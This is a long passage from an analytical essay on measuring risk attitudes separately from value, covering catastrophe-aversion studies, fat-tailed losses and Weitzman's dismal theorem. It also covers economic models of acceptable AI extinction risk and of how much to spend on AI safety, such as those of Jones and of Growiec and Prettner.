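The study of farmers provides the best evidence for two scales. It included many farmers, the uncertain prices it used were part of their work, and a simple exponential curve described the relation between u and v at every price level. The 1985 experiment also supports two scales, because the scales rarely coincided.

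Probability weighting could have produced some of these gaps. The average weighting function lowers the weight of the better outcome when its probability is above about one third, which looks like relative risk aversion, and raises it when the probability is lower, which looks like risk seeking. An analyst who assumes expected utility could therefore find either attitude in a person who has neither, depending on the probabilities in the questions. But the average function cannot explain why people who answer the same questions differ so much in the direction of their attitudes. Those differences would require people to weight probabilities differently or have different f's.

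The Cachan experiment favours a single scale, because one correction from outside the study was enough to make the results of all four methods agree. But it included only a few dozen students, and the paper calls for much larger samples to test the idea for individuals. The migraine results fit a single scale less well, since weighting alone did not close the gap.

People may also both distort probabilities and have a modest f. When the questions offered a high chance of the better outcome, it seems safer, on the present evidence, to treat a measured k as an upper limit on how much of a person's caution comes from f. It also seems safer to repeat the questions with other probabilities before using k for anything important.

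### Attitudes to accidents with many deaths

In another group of studies, people choose between policies that put lives at risk. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews these studies. It calls people catastrophe averse if, given two options with the same expected number of deaths, they prefer the one whose possible death tolls vary less, and catastrophe accepting if they prefer the one whose possible tolls vary more.

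Most of the evidence suggests that the public is catastrophe accepting, though people who worry about global threats often assume it is catastrophe averse. Of the 19 results in the review's table, 13 indicate catastrophe acceptance, three indicate aversion and three are mixed.

Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Baruch Fischhoff varied the number of deaths up to 100,000, and in every version at least 70% of his subjects chose a gamble over a certain loss of life.

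The exceptions include 22 senior French officials, who were strongly averse to accidents with 100 or 1,000 deaths, and respondents to a survey on nuclear accidents, who focused on the size of the loss and largely ignored its probability. Rheinberger and Treich advise caution about the officials' answers, since people responsible for local safety may have other constraints in mind. For road accidents, Rheinberger had found acceptance rather than aversion. The contrast with nuclear accidents fits the idea that people judge a danger partly by how much they dread it and how little control they have over it.

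Framing also has a strong effect. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of participants chose the certain programme. When they were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. James Druckman later described each option in both ways, and 43% chose the certain programme.

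Some of the evidence for catastrophe acceptance has more to do with fairness. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin described 100 islanders at risk from a disease, with a limited supply of serum. With equal doses, each islander would have a 10% chance of dying. If half the islanders got all the serum, their chance would be 5% and everyone else's would be 15%. Ten deaths are expected either way, and 52 of the 53 subjects chose equal doses. That option is technically the more catastrophic one, but the standard deviation of the death toll is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference nobody is likely to care about. The subjects' judgements of which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

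Even the clearer results cannot separate v from the risk attitude. If each extra death is as bad to a person as the one before, catastrophe acceptance means they are relatively risk seeking. But many people seem to feel additional deaths less as the total rises, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. Their v then flattens at high death tolls, so a gamble on a large accident looks better to them than its expected deaths suggest, even if k is zero.

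In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated that the badness of an accident rises with the number of deaths to the power 0.84. An accident that kills six people is then as bad as about 4.5 accidents that kill one each. He called the exponent a coefficient of risk aversion, but it could equally describe how bad people find the deaths when no gamble is involved.

People usually overweight small probabilities, which should make them more averse to rare catastrophes, so it is puzzling that acceptance of such catastrophes is common. Rheinberger and Treich think it more likely that other psychological effects outweigh probability weighting than that people stop weighting probabilities when lives are at stake. They also stress that the choices were hypothetical, that few respondents are used to deciding for a whole society, and that most studies involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk.

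### Surveys about AI and catastrophe

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports an Australian survey that asked 933 people about trading the benefits of AI against catastrophic risk. Eighty per cent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

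Respondents could support the delay without being averse to risk, although their answers sound very cautious. If catastrophe is worth 0 and a good future without the delay is worth 100, a risk-neutral person would support the delay if it lowered the value of a good future by less than 4.5 points. Someone with k = 0.02 would support it if it lowered that value by less than 12.7 points. Many respondents may simply think they would lose very little by waiting ten years for advanced AI.

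The refusal of a 1% risk is harder to explain this way. If catastrophe is worth 0 and the world with both benefits is worth 100, a risk-neutral person would refuse only if the benefits added less than one point, and someone with k = 0.02 would refuse only if they added less than about three. A person who thinks they add ten points would need a k of about 0.039 to refuse. With that k, she would value an even chance of catastrophe or the better world no more than a certain outcome worth 17.

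Half of Australians may really be that cautious, but there are other explanations. Someone who counts all future generations may think even these benefits are tiny compared with what a catastrophe would destroy. Others may object on principle to imposing the risk on people who have not agreed to it. Respondents may also doubt the 1% figure, since only 23% of them trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Rheinberger and Treich warn that people sometimes replace the probabilities in a question with their own.

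The survey doesn't contradict the studies of accidents, because its respondents did not have to choose between a large catastrophe and many small ones with the same expected deaths. American polls are even harder to interpret in terms of k. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of voters would prefer stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead. Two voters with the same attitude to risk could disagree about this if they value the lead differently.

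### From francs and crop prices to extinction

The Cachan students considered sums of up to about $5,000 on average, and the farmers considered the prices of their crops. Both groups could carry on with their lives after a bad result. Most of the studies of accidents also considered accidents that would leave society intact, although one by Cass Sunstein included a risk of 200 million deaths and again found catastrophe acceptance.

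Extending the fitted curves far beyond these ranges gives strange results. If Rheinberger's exponent for road accidents held for an event that killed everyone in the world, those eight billion deaths would be only as bad as about 210 million separate deaths. That figure also leaves out everyone who would have lived later, since future generations are outside the scope of a road safety study.

The two readings of the experiments also lead to very different conclusions about extinction. Consider the funder whose answer to the two-thirds question suggested a k of 1.3. Suppose that one unit of v is the difference between FF 5,000 and FF 26,810 and, very conservatively, that a good future is only 1,000 units better than extinction. If her caution comes from f and k stays constant, she will value an even chance of extinction or a good future the same as a certain outcome 0.05% of the way from extinction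 to the good future. If it comes from the average weighting function, the equivalent outcome is about 42% of the way, the same fraction as for an even chance of the two sums of money.

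## What extreme tails do to each scale

In the running example, catastrophe scores 0 and a good world scores 100, so no option can lose more than 100 points. But an analyst may not know the worst that could happen. If she believes only that larger losses are less likely than smaller ones, her result depends on whether the probabilities fall faster than the losses grow.

### Losses with a power-law tail

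Suppose the future brings a loss of L points of value, where L is at least 1 and the chance of losing more than l points is l^(−α). This is called a power-law tail. With α = 2, the chance of losing more than 10 points is 1%, and the chance of losing more than 100 is 0.01%. A smaller α makes the tail fatter, which means extreme losses are more likely.

Riskless value is v = −L. The expected loss is the 1 point that is certain, plus the chances of exceeding each larger loss:

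1 + ∫₁^∞ l^(−α) dl = α/(α − 1)

This is finite only if α is greater than 1.

Suppose the analyst is relatively risk averse and gives a loss of L a disutility of L^b, with b above 1. The chance that L^b exceeds y is y^(−α/b), a power law with exponent α/b instead of α. Expected utility is therefore finite only if α is greater than b.

The exponential f, which follows from a constant k, is far more sensitive to the tail because disutility grows as e^(kL). With k = 0.02 and α = 2, doubling the loss from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter but multiplies e^(kL) by about 485 million. Far enough out, each further stretch of the tail adds more disutility than the one before, so expected utility is minus infinity. This holds for every α and k above 0, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power.

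The problem is easy to miss in a simulation. With these numbers, the contributions to disutility shrink until losses reach 150 points, then grow. The chance of a loss above 150 is about 1 in 22,500, so a simulation that included no larger losses would appear to converge.

Weighting the probabilities with r(p) = p^a has a much milder effect. The chance of losing more than l is l^(−α), and the weighting counts it as 1 − (1 − l^(−α))^a, which is at most a · l^(−α). The weighted expected loss is therefore at most a times the ordinary one, and it is finite in exactly the same cases.

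| α | Expected loss | Weighted loss, a = 2 | Expected L² | Expected e^(0.02L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3 | infinite |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Suppose a free safety measure halves the chance of every loss above 10 points. It stochastically dominates doing nothing, so people should prefer it whatever their attitude to risk. With a constant positive k, however, expected utility is minus infinity with or without the measure. We can still choose the measure by dominance, but if it also lowers value by even a hundredth of a point in every outcome, it no longer dominates, and we cannot use expected utility to decide whether it is worth having.

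### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known case of this problem comes from the economics of climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) compares consumption today, set at 1, with uncertain consumption C about two centuries from now. Utility is C^(1 − η)/(1 − η), where η measures caution about proportional changes in consumption. Weitzman considers η = 2 plausible. If riskless value is the logarithm of consumption, as it was for Clara, this utility is the exponential f with k = η − 1.

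Weitzman derives a fat tail from uncertainty about a thin-tailed distribution. In his simplest case, consumption growth is normally distributed, but the spread is unknown. An analyst must estimate it from a limited number of observations, so she has to allow some chance that it is much larger than her estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student's t-distribution, which has a power-law tail. More observations or stronger prior knowledge make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of either removes it.

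The theorem concerns expected marginal utility, which determines how much consumption people would give up today for one sure extra unit in the future. If consumption has no lower limit, that amount is infinite for every η above 0, including η = 1, where k = 0 and the expectation of v can be finite. An analyst using riskless value may therefore be able to rank whole options without being able to put a finite value on a little extra future consumption.

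Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so nightmare scenarios besides climate change to which the theorem might apply, though he considers climate change the most worrying. He notes that orbits and past collisions give scientists a fairly good idea of how unlikely a large asteroid impact is. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

The fat tail depends on how the analyst represents ignorance. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, notes that another standard method, choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy, leads to a thin tail. But Millner also shows that the argument does not need fat tails. If η is at least 1, any positive probability of zero consumption makes expected utility minus infinity. At η = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, the same function as v. If an analyst uses that v and treats extinction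 as zero consumption, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction makes expected riskless value minus infinity.

### An infinite price and a finite budget

Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, argue that where Weitzman's measure applies, society should still devote only finite resources to protection, even though the first unit is worth an infinite price. Suppose a person with η = 2 consumes 1 unit today and expects the same later, but has a 1% chance of having nothing later. The first penny she saves is infinitely valuable because it keeps her from having nothing. Yet if her savings are certain to survive, she does best to save about 13% of today's consumption.

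Millner replies that this solution requires a way to move consumption into the future with certainty. Nobody has one for the worst climate outcomes, and savings would be useless after human extinction. When spending can only make a disaster less likely, the divergence may remain under any policy.

In one of Millner's examples, consumption falls with the square of warming, and warming has a power-law tail with α = 1. Disutility then grows as warming to the power b = 2(η − 1), so α exceeds b only if η is below 1.5. With a steeper damage estimate, which Millner takes from Weitzman's later work, η would have to be below about 1.15.

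An analyst might still rank options by ignoring losses beyond some limit and checking which option stays ahead as she raises the limit. The measure that halves the tail at a small cost passes this test. But Millner shows that in his model, when welfare diverges under every policy, the only policy this method could rank best is to spend all of present consumption on prevention, which few people would accept.

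### Is the utility function to blame?

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) objects to Weitzman's kind of utility function. It implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 10 to the power −1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

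He also doubts that the tail is fat enough. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimates the exponent that describes how quickly large falls in output become rarer as they get larger. It is about 4.2 for the whole sample of disasters and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He calculates that with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is more caution than economists normally observe. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but much weaker evidence about a disaster that affects every country at once, because a country that collapses alone can still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

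Millner agrees with Nordhaus about the utility function and proposes one that is finite at zero consumption. A single parameter controls how low utility is at that point. In his example, moving the parameter from 0.001 to 1 changes the present worth of a sure unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Raising it above 1 makes little further difference.

If v has no lower limit, giving u one has the awkward result that the person is relatively risk seeking about some very bad outcomes. An f that always rises and never gets steeper as v rises must fall without limit as v falls, so an f with a lower limit must get steeper somewhere. For someone who is relatively risk averse throughout, u can have a lower limit only if v has one too, which means that the worst outcome has a finite score.

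### One case, two caps

Capping the possible loss at a finite worst outcome makes expected utility finite, so the analyst can rank her options again, but the ranking can depend on the cap.

Suppose a funder must choose between two projects, again with α = 2 and k = 0.02. The incident project prevents every loss of up to 10 points, which covers 99% of cases. The disaster project halves the chance of every loss above 10 points. A prevented loss becomes zero. Extinction is the worst outcome, so losses in the formula are capped at the loss from extinction. The table gives the gain from each project, with utility scaled so that small losses count about the same in u as in v.

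| Loss from extinction | Incident project, v | Disaster project, v | Incident project, u | Disaster project, u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 1.85 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 1.85 | 3.02 |

The incident project has much higher riskless value than the disaster project whether the loss from extinction is capped at 100 points or 500. It also has higher utility at a cap of 100, but lower utility at 500, and the ranking switches at about 465. At a cap of 1,000, the disaster project would be worth about 13,600, so it would outrank almost everything else on the funder's list.

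The reversal depends on keeping k at 0.02. If the funder had found k by considering an even chance of safety or extinction, she would have to lower it to 0.004 to keep the same answer when extinction moves from 100 to 500 points. The disaster project would then be worth only 0.11, against 1.81 for the incident project. A funder who measures k on small stakes and extrapolates will therefore be far more sensitive to the cap than one who measures it on extinction itself, though the second funder has to trust answers about a gamble that nobody can really imagine.

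Weitzman's own cap has a similar effect. He sets a floor on consumption below which civilisation ends, and derives it from the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower chance of that happening. At a rate of 100, society would give up about 1% of its consumption to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of civilisation ending, and the floor is about 1% of present consumption. At a rate of 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%, and Weitzman calculates that society would give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of civilisation ending. For the same 0.5% chance, his formula gives 33% at a rate of 100.

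He concedes that such results depend on "artificial constraints or parameters that we really do not understand". He concludes that analysts should keep the tail in their calculations and admit how much their results depend on it, because cutting it off amounts to setting small probabilities to zero.

Millner is more optimistic, arguing that any limit on utility, however low, removes the problem when the aim is only to choose between policies. He relies on a theorem by the economist and mathematician Graciela Chichilnisky. If utility is bounded and one option is better than another, there is a positive probability threshold below which changes to outcomes cannot reverse the ranking, provided the total probability of those outcomes stays under it. But the theorem doesn't specify how small the threshold is. When extinction counts as a loss of 500 points, the disaster project ranks higher only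 because of losses above 100 points, which have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. An analyst of AI risk may well care about probabilities of that size, so the theorem gives her little reassurance.

### Where extinction belongs on v

Choosing the cap means judging how bad extinction is. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, defines the value of humanity's future as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This is a difference between two outcomes, so it doesn't require a special zero point and suits an interval scale such as v.

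In comparing the tail and broad programmes, only the relative size of two steps matters: the step from extinction to an impaired world and the step from an impaired world to a good one. The broad programme shifts ten percentage points of probability and the tail programme shifts four, so a risk-neutral funder would choose the tail programme only if the first step were more than 2.5 times as large as the second. In the example it is 1.5 times as large, so the funder would not choose the tail programme.

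Counting future generations makes extinction much worse, but it can make an impaired world much worse too, so it does not by itself settle the comparison in favour of the tail programme. Suppose the damage takes away 40% of the value of every life. If only people alive today count, an impaired world scores 60 on a scale from extinction (0) to a good world (100). If all future generations count and the damage is permanent, it still scores 60, because the gap between extinction and the impaired world grows in the same proportion as the gap between the impaired world and a good one.

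If the damage is instead temporary, lasting for 1% of humanity's future, and each period is worth the same, an impaired world scores 99.6. The tail programme then gains 3.98 points and the broad programme only 0.04. The case for the tail programme therefore depends heavily on whether humanity would recover from the other harms that AI might do. Greaves stresses that some catastrophes without extinction could be about as bad as extinction, such as a totalitarian regime that used advanced technology to control the world permanently.

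Whether lost future generations should count is a question in population ethics. On a total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction would normally be an enormous loss. Greaves notes that the implications are less clear on person-affecting views, which roughly hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering may not count extinction as bad, and some futures may be worse than extinction.

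Millner criticises climate economists for ignoring this question. Their models let consumption fall towards zero without letting the population fall, which he calls "manifestly absurd". He prefers a rule that subtracts a fixed critical level from each person's welfare and then adds up the differences. Creating a person then improves the world only if that person's welfare exceeds the critical level. An empty world scores zero, so extinction has a finite score.

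A critical level also brings extinction closer to an impaired world. Suppose that the good and impaired worlds have the same number of people, with average welfare of 100 in the good world and 60 in the impaired one. Subtracting a critical level of 30 leaves 70 and 30, which puts the impaired world 43% of the way from extinction to the good world. The tail programme then gains 1.7 points and the broad programme 5.7. A funder who accepts the total view would use the original scores, and so would disagree about v with a funder who uses the critical level, whatever their attitudes to risk.

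Tarsney and Wilkinson point out in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that, on the total view, the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected value of every option infinite or undefined. A scale of riskless value that counts future generations without limit can therefore fail in the same way as exponential utility, even though it includes no risk attitude.

### A separate weight for rare catastrophes

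Chichilnisky instead takes her theorem to show that expected utility gives too little weight to rare catastrophes, and she would add a separate term for them.

*Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) motivates this with an experiment from 1998. Subjects imagined a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and an offer of $220,000 to swallow one. About half refused. If they judged the offer by its expected value, they must have valued their lives at more than $220 trillion, while the usual estimates are $1.7 million to $7 million. A sufficiently curved utility function can explain these refusals. But some subjects said they would refuse however many harmless pills there were. Expected utility cannot explain that if death has a finite utility, because with enough harmless pills the risk becomes too small to outweigh the money.

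In its application to the pills, Chichilnisky's rule gives an option this score:

λ · (expected value) + (1 − λ) · (value of the worst possible outcome)

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and describes the person. The weight 1 − λ doesn't shrink as the catastrophe becomes less likely. Blasco and Chichilnisky calculate that someone who values her life at $3 million will refuse the $220,000, however small the risk of death, if her λ is below about 0.93. With λ = 0.9, she would still accept a small enough risk for anything over $300,000, whereas someone who gave death a utility of minus infinity would accept no payment.

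This rule explains the refusals, but it is a poor guide to the choice between the two programmes. Both leave some chance of catastrophe, so the worst possible outcome scores 0 for both and the second term doesn't affect their ranking. With λ = 0.9, the tail programme scores 72.4 and the broad programme 73.8, the same ranking as by expected value. The second term adds nothing for cutting the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6%, but it would add 6 points for removing the last one-in-a-billion chance, because the worst possible outcome would then be an impaired world. No AI safety programme can credibly promise to reduce the chance of catastrophe to exactly zero, so the second term would not affect most real choices.

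## How economic models of AI risk combine the two scales

Most economists who model AI risk score the future by how much people consume, using a utility function from the same family as Weitzman's. They also need a score for death, because they usually want to know how much extra consumption would make up for a chance of human extinction.

### One parameter with three jobs

The standard utility of a year with consumption c is:

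u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + ln c if γ = 1

Death has a utility of 0, so the constant ū determines how good it is to be alive. With γ = 2 and no constant, utility would be −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so death would always be better than living. Setting ū at 7 gives a year at today's consumption (c = 1) a utility of 6.

The parameter γ controls how fast the curve flattens. When consumption doubles, the utility of an extra pound falls to a half if γ = 1 and to a quarter if γ = 2. It sets both how quickly extra consumption loses value when there is no risk and how cautious people are about gambles over consumption. Because the models add up utility over many years, γ also sets how willing people are to shift consumption over time. People with a high γ who expect to be rich later have little reason to save now.

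Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has done much of the economic work on AI risk, and his slides (Jones 2025) show how easily risk aversion can be confused with the diminishing value of extra consumption. He labels γ = 2 or 3 "more risk averse", but explains the result by saying that we don't need a fourth flat-screen TV, which is a point about how much value extra consumption adds.

An analyst can split γ into value and risk attitude, as with Weitzman's η, by taking riskless value to be ln c. Putting this v into the exponential f gives:

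u = (1 − e^(−k · ln c))/k = (1 − c^(−k))/k

Apart from the choice of unit and zero, this is −c^(−k). The standard utility has the same shape when 1 − γ = −k, so γ = 1 + k.

A γ of 2 can therefore describe someone who cares equally about every doubling of consumption and has a k of 1. It can also describe someone whose riskless value is −1/c and whose k is 0. For that person, doubling today's consumption matters exactly as much as going from that doubled level to infinity. As in Clara's case, choices between gambles over consumption can't show which description is right. Other splits are possible, but if v has the standard form and some risk attitude remains, k is constant only when v is the logarithm.

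### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks when society should use a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. A journal published the final version in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption per person. The expected loss from another year of AI is then 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop using AI when it is worth ten times as much, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

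If the yearly risk is 1% and γ = 1, people should stop using the technology after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and they should never use the technology at either value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

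He also considers a one-time risk of extinction in exchange for permanently faster growth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table gives the largest risk that a planner maximising expected utility would accept.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Immediate infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

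Infinite consumption is hardly worth more than 10% growth when γ is 2 or 3, because utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, a year at today's consumption has a utility of 6 and no year can have more than 7, so success can add at most 1 while extinction takes away 6. If consumption would otherwise never grow, the planner would accept a risk of up to one in seven for infinite consumption. With ordinary growth, people approach the ceiling even without AI, so AI mainly gets them there sooner and the acceptable risk falls to 7.1%. With γ at 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers a γ above 1.

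Longer lives differ from higher consumption because an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, however rich people already are. Halving the death rate therefore raises the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%. When Jones gives the distant future much more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls to 3.1% without longer lives but rises to 91% with them.

These large numbers depend on an implicit assumption that the planner is neutral about gambles over the number of years lived. The planner is neutral because the model applies curvature only to consumption within each year. If we score extinction 0 and the successful AI future 1, and apply an exponential f with k = 1 to the whole future, the acceptable risk for 10% growth with longer lives falls from 29% to about 20%. On a scale of that length, k = 1 is roughly the value at which the preferred choice switches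 between the tail and broad programmes.

### What changes with the reading of γ

Jones's results are the same whether γ = 2 describes value or risk attitude, as long as the utility function stays fixed. This interpretation starts to matter when someone proposes a different attitude to risk.

Suppose a government accepts Jones's utility with γ = 2 but decides that public policy should be neutral towards risk in value. If all the curvature is in v, k is already 0 and the acceptable risk for 10% growth stays at 4.9%. If v is logarithmic and k is 1, the government must set k to 0 and use v directly, which raises the acceptable risk to about 58%.

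That is even more than the 36% that a planner with γ = 1 would accept, because death gets a milder score at γ = 2. Jones resets ū for each γ so that a year of life is always worth six years' consumption. Death is then as bad as living on 0.25% of today's consumption at γ = 1, but only as bad as living on a seventh of it at γ = 2, because risk aversion explains part of what people will pay to avoid death. The government removes the risk aversion but keeps the milder score for death.

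An analyst could instead keep the scores from γ = 1 and raise k to 1. The acceptable risk would then be about 0.08%, but a year of life would be worth about 400 years' consumption, compared with the six that Jones started with. The effect of greater risk aversion in these models therefore depends on whether the analyst holds fixed how bad death is or how much people pay to avoid small risks of it.

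All these calculations apply f separately to each year, which links the planner's attitude to risk with their willingness to shift consumption over time. Applying f once, to the discounted value of the whole future, separates the two. When the scores from γ = 1 are averaged over all years with Jones's discounting, extinction scores 0, ordinary growth 7 and growth of 10% a year 11. With k at about 0.4, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%, as in Jones's result for γ = 2. Infinite consumption would have infinite value v, but the planner would accept a risk of at most 6.1% to get it, because f is bounded.

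The ceiling can therefore come from either scale. If v has a ceiling, people who are already rich gain little from further growth, even when it is perfectly safe. If only f has one, safe growth may still be extremely valuable, but the planner will not risk humanity's survival to get it.

### A tolerated risk of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions. They compare a world where humans stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one where AI takes over all important decisions. If the AI reliably pursues human welfare, growth may reach 30%. If its goals are wrong, people may die immediately or later. In their main case, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year and has a γ of 1.5, which they write as θ.

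This planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but that is a slip, since the paper's table and later discussion both give 0.28%. If extinction is certain to follow eventually, the planner would accept the takeover only if humanity had at least 196 years left. If the danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never accept the takeover.

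The acceptable immediate risk is 45% at γ = 1 and about 0.001% at γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, but their score for death explains much of this sensitivity. Their utility function is:

u(C) = (C^(1 − γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

C is consumption as a multiple of a subsistence minimum. Living at that minimum has a utility of 0, the same as death. With v = ln C and k = γ − 1, the utility function is exactly the exponential f. Raising γ therefore raises k and leaves death at the same point on v, whereas raising γ in Jones's model moves that point.

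The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum, so for a person who now consumes $47,000 a year, death is only as bad as living on one dollar a year. At that ratio, a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption at γ = 1, about 430 at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 at γ = 2. Keeping the growth rates, the discounting and γ = 1.5, but setting the value of a year of life at Jones's six years' consumption, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The same change at γ = 2 raises it from 0.001% to about 8%.

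The 0.28% figure could still be right. Someone who counts future generations could reasonably value a year of humanity's survival at far more than people pay for a year of their own lives. Growiec and Prettner also argue that humanity should accept a lower risk of extinction than individuals accept of death, since individuals can leave children behind. But the 0.28% comes from where they set the subsistence minimum, and that choice would need a separate argument.

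They also acknowledge as a weakness that the same γ governs both risk and the smoothing of consumption over time. They leave to later work Epstein–Zin preferences, a more general kind of utility that lets the two differ. They suggest that a γ of 1 or less could partly represent decisions by a few political leaders or heads of AI companies who are unusually willing to take risks. This makes sense only if γ measures attitude to risk, because those leaders' willingness to take risks doesn't change how fast consumption loses value for everyone else.

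Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to eliminate the risk. They use γ = 1 because with a higher γ the planner would give up nearly everything or refuse to develop the AI at all. Suppose that a takeover carries a 1% risk of immediate extinction and, if people survive that, a 1% risk of extinction 50 years later. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. In the main case, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the figure is 25%. These percentages are the most that perfect safety would be worth to the planner, and the calculation does not address whether research could achieve it.

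### The value of a statistical life

Estimates of how bad death is usually rely on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people will pay $1,000 each to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them will together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of around $10 million when they set safety rules. Jones divides $10 million by the 40 years a typical adult has left to get his figure of $250,000 for a year of life.

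The figure provides an exchange rate between money and small changes in the risk of death, which determines ū once the analyst has chosen γ. It doesn't determine γ, because different pairs of values make a year of life worth six years' consumption: γ = 1 with ū = 6, γ = 2 with ū = 7, and γ = 3 with ū = 6.5. The table shows how much of this year's consumption a person would give up to remove a risk of losing this year of life. The amount is nearly the same under all three utility functions when the risk is small, but differs when the risk is large.

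| Risk removed | Multiplying by six | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 38% | 33% |
| 50% | 300% | 95% | 75% | 62% |

Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the size of a risk works well enough when the resulting willingness to pay is 1% of consumption, but a large risk can give a figure like 300%, which nobody could pay.

The figure also describes u because it comes from choices under risk, so it cannot be used to separate how bad death is from how people treat risk. For instance, rank-dependent utility with a = 2 gives a small risk of the worst outcome about twice its probability as a weight, so a person who pays as if her life were worth $10 million may value it at $5 million on the riskless scale.

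People who buy safer cars are thinking about their own deaths in a world that carries on without them, so their choices are weak evidence of how bad it would be to lose future generations. Jones's planner treats the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, because each person has the same chance of dying in either case. He notes that many people's instincts differ, and that respecting those instincts could lower the acceptable level of risk.

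### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI will be developed and asks what share of GDP should go to making it safer. At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much of that is worth spending depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

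In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. Jones sets γ at 2 and gives future generations no weight. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, or if a life is worth $5 million. Adding one future generation as large as the present one to the main case raises the best share to 29.5%.

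Jones doesn't report results for other values of γ, but his equations make it easy to try them. If s is the share of GDP spent each year, the removable risk shrinks by a factor of 2^(10s). With the value of life fixed at $10 million, the best share in the main case satisfies:

2^(10s) = 4.23 · (1 − s)^γ

The number 4.23 combines the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of the life people have left. The best share to spend is 18.0% at γ = 1, 15.8% at γ = 2 and 14.2% at γ = 3. Greater curvature (a higher γ) slightly reduces spending, because giving up consumption lowers utility more.

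γ greatly affects whether Jones's planner should develop a risky AI, but it has very little effect on how much the planner should spend on making it safer. The development decision compares today's consumption with far higher levels, so it depends on the shape of the utility curve. The spending decision involves a modest cut in consumption and a small change in the risk of death, and the value of a statistical life already covers trade-offs of roughly that kind. For the same reason, whether γ represents value or risk attitude matters less to the spending decision, provided that the value of a statistical life stays fixed.

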